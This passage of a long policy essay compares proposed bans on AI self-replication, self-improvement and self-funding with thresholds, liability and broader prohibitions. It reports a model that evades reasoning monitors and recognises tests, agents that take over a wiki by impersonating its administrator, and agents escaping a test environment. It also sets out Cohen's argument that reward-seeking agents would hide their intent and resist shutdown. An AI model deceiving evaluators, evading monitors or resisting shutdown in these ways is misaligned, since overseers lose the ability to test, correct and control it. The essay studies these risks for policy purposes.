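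The rating led to closer supervision. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI evaluated Astra's behaviour, isolated its research environments better, and built a central system called Control Room that watches the models' tasks and can stop them before it let more of its staff use Astra in Codex, its programming tool. It then put the model on sale.

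Something similar had happened in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had become the company's first to reach the Critical level in that area. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Both GPT-6.2 models are also rated Critical. Infobae reports that OpenAI released them with tighter limits on help with hacking, and that these limits somewhat hinder legitimate security research. Supporters of thresholds can say the scheme worked as it should, since customers got the product and OpenAI restricted the dangerous part, but the label "Critical" could lead readers to expect that such a model would not be released.

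The same card reports a more serious problem for thresholds. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thresholds depend on measuring capability correctly, and if a model does worse in a test than it could, the developer will choose safeguards for a weaker model than the one it has. thezvi worries about this in the biological tests and does not expect OpenAI's extra monitoring to be enough when it would matter most.

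### Warning levels in front of a red line

Thresholds and red lines can work together. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 kept the Beijing red lines and added "early-warning thresholds", defined as levels of capability that indicate a model may cross or come close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would submit a safety case showing with high confidence that the model is unlikely to do harm, and a state could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or deployment. Gardels prints the scientists' recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

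For a red line against unapproved replication, for example, testers could split replication into four steps: renting a server, transferring the weights, starting the copy and keeping it online. The model would attempt each step in a sealed environment, and the warning level might be success at any three. A regulator would then step in while the agent still needed help with the remaining step, and the agents that small firms use to answer mail would never trigger a safety review.

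A warning level only works if it is further below the red line than a model can improve between tests. If a single training run takes a model from two steps to all four, the warning comes too late. Testing more often during training helps, but the Venice scientists conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They therefore wanted monitoring to continue after release, with automatic shutdown of any model operating outside the conditions its safety case assumed.

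### The essays of 30 November 2026

Two companies proposed new limits on the same day. Anthropic's head, Amodei, set out five principles for American legislation on frontier AI. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The law could also block the training or use of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports.

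The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

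Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company can use the new model for safety and security work from the start, and that Amodei describes its voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

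A waiting period avoids much of the trouble with defining self-improvement, because an inspector can easily check whether 60 days have passed. But someone still has to decide which models have "significantly greater" capabilities, and a company that made many small improvements might never trigger the rule. Someone also has to separate safety research from capability research, although a tool that finds faults in a model's reasoning may serve both. And since Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, lawmakers would have to decide whether a company may use a partly trained model before the waiting period starts.

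Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would cap the gap in intelligence between AI systems and people, because people may be unable to control a system they cannot begin to understand, however well its developers have aligned it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the essay emphasizes monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. This condition might already be a constraint, because GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks earlier, was better at evading monitors in some tests.

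Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and at one in five it has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But it is a poor guide to how far a model exceeds people, because language models already predict text better than people do. It also would not reflect improvements in an agent's scaffold, which can make the same model far more capable without changing its predictions. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

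### How a waiting period slows a feedback loop

Building successor models gets faster because each new model speeds up research on the next. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates the initial speed-up from automating AI software research at 2 to 20 times, limited by the time needed to run experiments and train models. A waiting period holds back the newest model, so researchers must keep using the previous one.

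In an invented example of this effect, a company finishes training model A on day 0. Before A, the research for a new model took 120 days. Each new model doubles the speed of research, so A would cut this to 60 days, B to 30, and so on. Training always takes another 60 days. During a waiting period, the company uses the best model it is allowed to use. The table gives the day each successor is ready.

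| Model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 | 127 | 150 | 165 |
| C | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| D | 285 | 306 | 360 | 375 |
| E | 353 | 381 | 435 | 450 |
| F | 416 | 448 | 503 | 525 |

Five waits of 14 days add up to 70 days, but model F arrives only 32 days late. The older model does useful work during each wait. If the new model is g times as fast as the old one, and the research outlasts the wait, a wait of W days costs

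W × (1 − 1/g) days.

The delay is half the wait if the new model is twice as fast as the old one, and nine tenths of it if the new model is ten times as fast, so a wait slows the loop most when the jump between models is large. Later in the example, the delay is less than half the wait, because the older model is fast enough to finish the research before the wait is over. Five 90-day waits add up to 450 days, but they delay model F by only 109 days.

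Häggström made a similar calculation to show how little the 14-day waits would achieve. He supposed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would lead to an AI that nobody could stop, and that no progress took place during the waits. The waits would then delay that AI by a total of 84 days. His assumption of no progress seems too generous to Amodei, since research would continue during the waits.

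A 60-day wait also gives evaluators 60 days to examine every model before it does research for its successor. Without a wait, the research for model F takes less than four days, so nobody could examine E before it had shaped F. This time for examination seems to me a stronger argument for waiting periods than the later arrival dates, provided that evaluators can find a hidden fault in that time and that somebody may extend the wait when they do. Evaluators would also have to work quickly, because under the 90-day wait E is finished on day 450, while D is still under examination until day 465.

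### Companies that set and revise their own limits

The obvious objection to thresholds is that they do little to limit a company that chooses them, tests its own models against them and rewrites them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's original policy, for example, included a pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that a unilateral pause made little sense while rivals continued. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies will tend to use such exceptions when several of them are close to the same dangerous capability, which is when limits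 are most needed.

The developers can reply that they have sometimes held back to their own disadvantage. Anthropic postponed its training by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's essay says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The companies also leave some of the measuring to others. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These are real improvements, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, and outside assessors have no power to stop it, though they can publish a warning.

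Amodei wants to put the thresholds into law. He argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom), and he warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). After what Anthropic did in February, it is hard to disagree with him. The company had already argued in June that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, have asked the American government to help develop the tools for such coordination. Their statement does not call for a pause, and some signatories doubt whether deliberate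 pacing would do more good than harm (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

This does not satisfy supporters of bans. Häggström objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors must do the same. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

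A legal threshold that can block training is a conditional ban, so the disagreement is partly about whether anyone can tell when a developer has met the condition. Business Standard points out that there is currently no common method for determining whether a model can safely help train its successor. Russell would make the developer wait until it had proof of safety. When a model reached OpenAI's High level, the company added safeguards and went ahead.

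## The case that these bans aim at the wrong thing

Bans and thresholds both regulate what AI systems may do or are able to do. A third group of critics would hold people responsible for the harm they do with AI systems, instead of regulating the systems themselves.

Critics' best argument is that the forbidden powers are ordinary. A web shop's hosting system starts extra copies of the shop's program when traffic rises and closes them when it falls. A phone installs a new version of its own operating system overnight, and a firm's accounting program pays the electricity bill. An agent that did these things would be no more dangerous for doing them. People object to theft, deception and sabotage, which are crimes whether or not the culprit uses an AI agent. A ban on copying would therefore catch many harmless operators but would not apply to a thief whose agent never copied itself.

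There is also a democratic argument for waiting for actual harm. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, told Robert Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public is supposed to act first. He also worried about locking society into something suboptimal. If lawmakers ban a power before anyone has misused it, they have to guess which version of it will matter.

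### What existing law already covers

Four bodies of law deal with most of the harmful cases. Computer-crime statutes punish people who access a machine without permission. Fraud law punishes lying to obtain money or property, and money-laundering law punishes people who knowingly move the proceeds of crime. Under product liability, manufacturers pay for injuries that defective goods cause, often even if nobody was careless. A revised EU directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Someone who sent out an agent to fund itself through phishing and install itself on hacked servers could face charges under the first three.

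Courts have already dealt with a program that copied itself, and they did not need a definition of replication to do so. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread across the early internet. He had not meant to damage anything, but the worm multiplied far faster than he expected and slowed thousands of computers to a crawl. Although no statute mentioned self-replicating programs, a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. The conviction came more than a year after the worm, though, and the delay did little harm only because administrators had been able to clean their machines.

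The case against Morris also depended on a person who intended the break-in. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. They imitated its administrator with an account name that replaced the Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such agents because it treats software as a person and obscures important issues. The word does draw attention away from the company that ran them. But if nobody at the company meant the agents to do this, a prosecutor would struggle to find a defendant. The wiki's owner could sue for carelessness, but the damages would probably be small. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months before disclosing it. A victim who doesn't know whose agents they were has nobody to sue.

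Existing law does not cover a less dramatic case. Suppose a programmer lets an agent sell translations and gives it access to a bank account. The agent earns money, rents a second server and starts a copy of itself there. The programmer loses interest and stops checking, and the two copies become twenty. None of the four bodies of law applies, because the hosting company agreed to the rental, the customers got their translations, the agent earned its money legally and nobody was injured.

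If one of the twenty copies later does serious damage, the programmer may not know how many there are or where to find them. So although a defender of existing law can reply that a case without a victim is no reason to legislate, it would be better to require from the start that anyone who runs an agent know about every copy and be able to stop it. Such a law would still apply to a person, and it could be enforced before any harm occurred. European regulators can already fine a company for protecting personal data badly, even if no one has stolen any. In practice, however, this requirement would forbid much the same conduct as a ban on unapproved replication, so the two sides disagree less about copying than they seem to.

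Supporters of liability also answer the charge that it comes too late by arguing that a company expecting to pay for harm will take care beforehand. But this incentive is weakest, relative to the harm, for disasters large enough to bankrupt the company, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has agents with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. The company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so liability gives it at most a hundredth of the incentive it should have. That fraction shrinks as the possible damage grows.

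### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think liability has limits, because it is often hard to prove what caused a harm and the fear of lawsuits can hold back useful technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue for resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. Defenders prepare so that an attack or accident is less likely to do damage and any damage is smaller.

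The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses the internet as its main example. It recounts that when worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, built better browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and patched faster, all without restricting access to computers. Measures like these protect a machine from any attacker, including an agent whose operator ignores a ban. Against self-copying agents, the equivalent would be patched servers, hosting companies that check who their customers are, and banks that notice accounts with no real person behind them.

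Kapoor and Narayanan want a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. They set it higher if a measure anticipates harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online at all. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

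A ban on self-replication is clearly anticipatory, but the other two criteria fit it less well. The encryption controls burdened programmers for what criminals might do with their work. When an agent copies itself without instructions, there may be no criminal, and the obvious party to hold responsible is whoever runs the agent. A ban that a legislature had debated and passed would not bypass normal lawmaking either. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly writing about people who misuse AI, and their argument is weaker when no person has misused it.

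This argument is stronger on whether a restriction can last. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and anyone can download some models' weights. To stop everyone from building a self-copying agent, governments would soon have to control those downloads too. If they relied on download controls alone, a leak or a cheaper training method could undo the policy.

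The two authors acknowledge weaknesses in their own proposal. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites before internet defences improved, and government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. Resilience also needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which they admit the American federal government handles badly. They concede that some of their measures, such as releasing open models and promoting competition, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That concession matters most here, because resilience assumes that people can still repair the damage after each shock, and supporters of bans worry about a shock that would leave people unable to do so.

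### Weak and strong recursion

Ball applies a similar argument to self-improvement, but he would forbid one form of it. In a November 2026 post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new track, and programmers use software to write software. AI companies have used AI this way for years. In strong recursion, a technology could "autonomously plan and execute the development of its successor". As far as Ball knows, this has never happened, and human reproduction doesn't count because parents do not design their children's brains.

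He would leave weak recursion legal and regulate the companies that practise it, with outside evaluators, audits and published incident reports. He wants laws worldwide to prevent AI from controlling its successors' development with little or no practical human oversight. Because this prohibition depends on whether people keep control, and not on the technical capabilities he uses in his definition, a company could legally own a system capable of strong recursion, provided that its staff really supervised the work.

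Ball has an interest in where this line falls, since his rule would permit what his employer, OpenAI, does now. He has led its Strategic Futures team, which advises the company's leadership on policy and covers recursive self-improvement, since July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. He writes that the post gives only his own views. His job does not fully explain them, since he had already argued against a ban on superintelligence in the debate that Shapira hosted, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

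The public evidence supports his claim that only the weak form exists. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. It adds that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, so outsiders would have trouble telling when a system started to do either.

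"Practical" control is the weak point of the proposal, because control has no settled definition. If an engineer approves 500 agent-written changes a day but reads only ten of them, one inspector might call that control and another might call it a rubber stamp. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, complain that even people who write extensively about losing control of AI do not first establish what control is.

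Ball's other writing makes the difficulty look worse. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February, he expected AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view, without one recognisable event. *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI lecture that Zvi credits to Ball in *AI #195*, describes a company whose AI does nearly everything better than people can. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". An AI company under that pressure could move from weak to strong recursion by giving up one small decision at a time. A law that applied only at the end of that process would need an early-warning threshold like the one the Venice scientists proposed.

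Ball's rule is also closer to the Beijing red line than his criticism of bans suggests. The red line makes an exception for human approval and assistance, so engineers could still direct their agents' research. Ball's rule is in one respect stricter than approval alone, because a manager could sign a form and still have no practical control. He attacks broader policies that would stop companies from using AI to improve AI at all.

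### What "self" refers to

A ban on self-improvement also has to specify what is improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and argues that where people draw the boundary around a system affects what they think it can do. An agent that rewrites its own instructions has not improved itself if the self is only the model's weights. But if the self includes the training code, the graders and the staff who choose the goals, an AI company's ordinary development work already counts as self-improvement.

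His more technical objection is about the signal that guides the improvement. In much current training, a model writes an answer, a computer checks it, and the process reinforces the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works well for mathematics and code, but nobody has an equally reliable automatic check for whether a research question is worth asking. Salvaggio expects a closed loop without new signals from outside to behave like a microphone beside its own loudspeaker, where repetition drowns out everything else. He cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents the research questions of unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed.

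That experiment covered only two papers, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Even if Salvaggio is right about the limits, a ban on fully automated development of successors would burden developers little while nobody can do it. His question about the "self" is harder to dismiss, but lawmakers could avoid the word by listing the parts an agent may not change without permission and covering successors in a separate clause.

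### Medicine, maintenance and rivals

Ball thinks a revolution in medicine is achievable soon but requires AI that is better at synthetic biology. A ban on using AI to improve AI would delay such systems. He does not estimate the delay, and doctors and researchers would keep the models they already have, but even a year could be decisive for a patient waiting for a new treatment. Bans on replication and self-funding would matter much less here, because a laboratory that uses agents to search for drugs can approve the copies it needs and pay for its own servers.

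Software maintenance is a more mixed case. Ball points out that when AI finds a flaw in a program, the flaw was already there for an enemy to exploit. A narrow ban on building successors would not affect today's searches, because an agent can look for flaws without building a successor. But a company might want a maintenance agent to install itself on thousands of machines and update itself. A ban with no exception for human approval, like the one in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, could stop this. A ban that accepted a single approval for the whole job would hardly interfere.

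AI companies also use AI to monitor their agents and to study how to make models safer, and Ball warns that safety would be far harder without this help. Lawmakers could exempt safety work, as Amodei's waiting period does, but they would have the same trouble telling it apart from capability research.

The argument about rival states applies mainly to bans on successor-building. A country whose AI builds better AI could gain a large military and economic advantage over one that has stopped such work. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that hostile states can match the leading models within months. This suggests that a country pausing alone would soon lose its lead, and that racing ahead would not preserve that lead for long. Both are reasons to seek an agreement with rivals before accepting such a ban. Letting an agent pay its own server bill gives a country no comparable advantage, so a government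 could ban self-funding without waiting for its rivals.

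## The case that bans on single powers leave out too much

Other critics object instead that a ban on copying, self-improvement and self-funding would forbid too little. An agent that obeyed all three rules could still empty a bank account or break into a power company's network. These critics would restrict the kinds of system people may build, and four of their proposals are alternatives to banning a short list of powers.

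### Four broader prohibitions

The proposal closest to today's products comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much the developer leaves to the model. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second it picks a branch of a program, at the third it chooses a tool and its settings, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints".

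Those last three words matter a great deal, because programming agents routinely write and run code. Presumably an agent confined to one folder would be acceptable, but not if it had free access to a network. Mitchell and colleagues argue for the line on the grounds that risk grows as users cede control. They based this on a review of product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and on reasoning about 14 values, such as privacy and safety. They did not measure how often agents at each level do harm.

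*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), objects to a type of goal-seeking. It defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. It proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Bengio and Russell, two of the five authors, had signed the Beijing red lines less than a month earlier, so they evidently saw no conflict between a narrow list and a broad prohibition.

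The third proposal is a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Yao and Zhipu's Zhang Peng among the signatories. All five had also signed the Beijing text.

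The fourth is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors of both countries. Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, whether people or AI systems did it. But none of the fifteen articles described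 in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) forbids agents from copying themselves or earning money.

These prohibitions are broader than the targeted bans, but they do not contain them. The table applies each to four invented cases.

| Case | Ban on the three powers | Mitchell and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked shopping agent empties its owner's bank account | Allowed | Allowed, if a payment tool was enough | Allowed, unless it is a very capable planner | Allowed |
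| An agent built on an existing model copies itself to a rented server | Forbidden | Forbidden, if it ran its own code outside its limits | Allowed, unless it is a very capable planner | Allowed |
| An agent pays its server bill from its own sales | Forbidden | Allowed, if the developer's tools were enough | Allowed, unless it is a very capable planner | Allowed |
| Engineers without AI help train a model far more capable than any person | Allowed | Forbidden only if they make it fully autonomous | Forbidden, if it plans over the long term | Forbidden |

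A government that wanted to prevent both the unapproved copy and the engineers' model would therefore need a narrow ban as well as a broad one. Almost nothing in the table covers the bank account, so the law on theft and fraud would have to deal with it.

### Harm that needs none of the three powers

Mitchell and colleagues give many examples of this kind. A stranger can hijack an agent and have it send out confidential files, or an agent with access to phone calls and social media can publish something intimate. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. The authority to launch missiles would have made those computers dangerous even if they could not copy themselves or earn money.

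The 1,200 agents that escaped from a developer's test environment are a more recent example, because an attack like theirs does not require copying, retraining or money. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reports in Persuasion that the head of America's National Security Agency said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti is arguing for a ban on superintelligence, but if the remark is accurate, one model under human direction can already break into systems that a hostile state would badly want to access.

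A defender of targeted bans can reply that nobody chose the three powers as a complete list of dangers. The Beijing statement has separate lines on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and the reason to ban replication is that people may be unable to reverse it. Scher and colleagues partly agree, since they think humanity could probably survive the harms from people using AI as a tool, including cyberattacks, economic disruption and new biological weapons. They consider an AI that permanently takes power from people a greater and less reversible danger. The incompleteness argument therefore defeats the case for narrow bans only if it includes a route to irreversible harm that uses none of the three powers.

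Suppose a company runs a million copies of its own agent, pays for the computers and has its engineers improve the model every month. The company has approved everything, so no agent has broken a rule, yet together the agents have the scale that METR feared from agents that multiply on their own. If they turned out to have harmful aims and were capable enough to resist being switched off, a ban on unapproved copying would have come too late to matter. The ban would still help against less capable agents, because the company could stop every copy it knew about. How much a targeted ban leaves out therefore depends on how capable the permitted systems become.

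### Skills that developers cannot remove one by one

The three powers are also hard to separate from abilities that customers want. An agent that can install a web shop on a rented server can install its own files there with much the same commands. It can fund itself with the same freelance programming it does for its owner's profit. If it can improve a client's program, it can probably improve its own scaffold. A developer who tried to train away an agent's ability to replicate would risk damaging its ability to manage servers.

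Developers can instead train a model to refuse, but Scher and colleagues point out that it is still relatively easy to write prompts that get around such training. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can also retrain it.

Cohen and colleagues' deeper reason for thinking the powers inseparable is the agent's motive. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the agent's behaviour a score, called reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Michael Cohen argued on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024 that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would be very good at obtaining reward. To make its future reward as secure as possible, it would have to eliminate threats to that reward, including people who might switch it off. Copies, money and a better scaffold would all help it do so. If a law took away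 one of them, the agent would still have a reason to look for others.

Testing would not reliably reveal this motive. If testers gave a dangerous agent a real chance to escape, it might take it. If they faked the chance, an agent that noticed would behave well until its release. Cohen expects such tests to work on weaker agents for years and then fail, perhaps without warning. GPT-6.2 Astra has shown signs of recognising tests, which makes this worry less hypothetical, though recognising a test falls far short of planning an escape.

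Cohen's argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and act rationally when it is uncertain. It must also consider that tampering with the source of its reward might benefit it, and be able to test this with little loss. A successful takeover must also be possible. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build those reliably.

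He also describes capable systems that should lack the motive. One purely imitates human behaviour. Another works with a person in a sealed room and values only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from events outside. If he is right, an agent can be skilled without wanting power. General programming ability may make replication possible, but how a developer trains the agent affects whether it would want to replicate. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as mostly imitators with some weak reinforcement learning on top.

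Inseparability is therefore a strong objection to any rule that requires a developer to remove the ability to replicate, but a weaker one to a rule about conduct. The law forbids burglary, for example, but lets locksmiths keep the skills they could use to burgle a house. The equivalent for an agent would be to keep its weights and the company's bank account out of its reach, which works only while the agent cannot break through those barriers.

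### Building up to the line

A list of forbidden powers also implies that developers may build anything not on it. If only unapproved copying is illegal, companies will compete to sell the most capable agents that do not copy themselves without approval. Each improvement is legal, but it makes a breach easier for an agent to commit and more damaging if it happens.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were considerably smaller, but the treaty soon prompted the leading navies to build new ones close to the maximum.

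Developers would also train models right up to the draft treaty on superintelligence's limit of 10^24 FLOP. But that limit is below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger, and slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A training run at the limit is therefore harmless if they have judged the margin correctly. A ban on replication has no such margin, because it applies at the dangerous act itself. The early-warning thresholds proposed in Venice would add such a margin.

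A margin in computing power shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability constant, a limit that starts at 10^24 would after t years have to fall to

10^24 / 3^t.

After four years that is about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take two years to reach the original limit but nine days to reach the new one. Inspectors would have to look for half a million dollars' worth of chips instead of a large data centre. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, though it calls restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea". If it limited only one, developers could advance through the other.

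Narrow definitions have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty limited to machine learning might encourage researchers to invent a kind of AI it did not cover. They therefore define AI broadly, but admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers.

### Broad bans are harder to define and to agree

That admission points to the main reply from supporters of narrow bans. The draft treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so in practice the treaty relies on computing power. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but before training a model, nobody can confidently predict what it will be able to do. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute writes in *Keep the Future Human* that limits should be as unambiguous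 as possible, and that limiting the capabilities of unpredictable software worldwide seems "a virtually impossible problem".

Cohen's category has the same difficulty. He told the Center for AI Policy that he was not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary around dangerous planners, and that a ban would certainly catch some harmless ones. He suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power needed to produce them, an approach he called crude. Which research to forbid is just as unsettled. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance under a treaty like MIRI's, but leaves open which research the treaty should restrict.

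The superintelligence statement avoided this problem by leaving the details open, which probably helped it attract signatures. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell, who also signed, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Diplomats would have to choose between these readings before writing a treaty.

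Supporters of the broad ban answer that it would at least be easier to monitor. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Miotti notes that satellites can see the data centres. An agent, by contrast, can copy itself, edit its files or pay a bill using a model that has already been trained. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check what an existing one is doing, and they expect checking existing models to get harder as models improve. But their treaty would still require inspectors to make sure that running models were not doing forbidden research.

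Getting governments to agree is the larger obstacle. A rival could gain a great deal by cheating on a ban on superintelligence, as it could with a ban on successor-building. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of America's technological lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. A government that thinks the chance is far lower, or that doubts the treaty would reduce it much, need not accept that argument.

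A narrow ban could be a first step. MIRI outlines a series of steps that starts with the United States and China jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, followed by shared information, notice of large training runs and then binding limits. Yet in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI advises against smaller steps that let AI research continue, because it believes the situation is already out of control. The two positions are compatible if the early steps are quick and lead to the later ones, but nobody can guarantee that.

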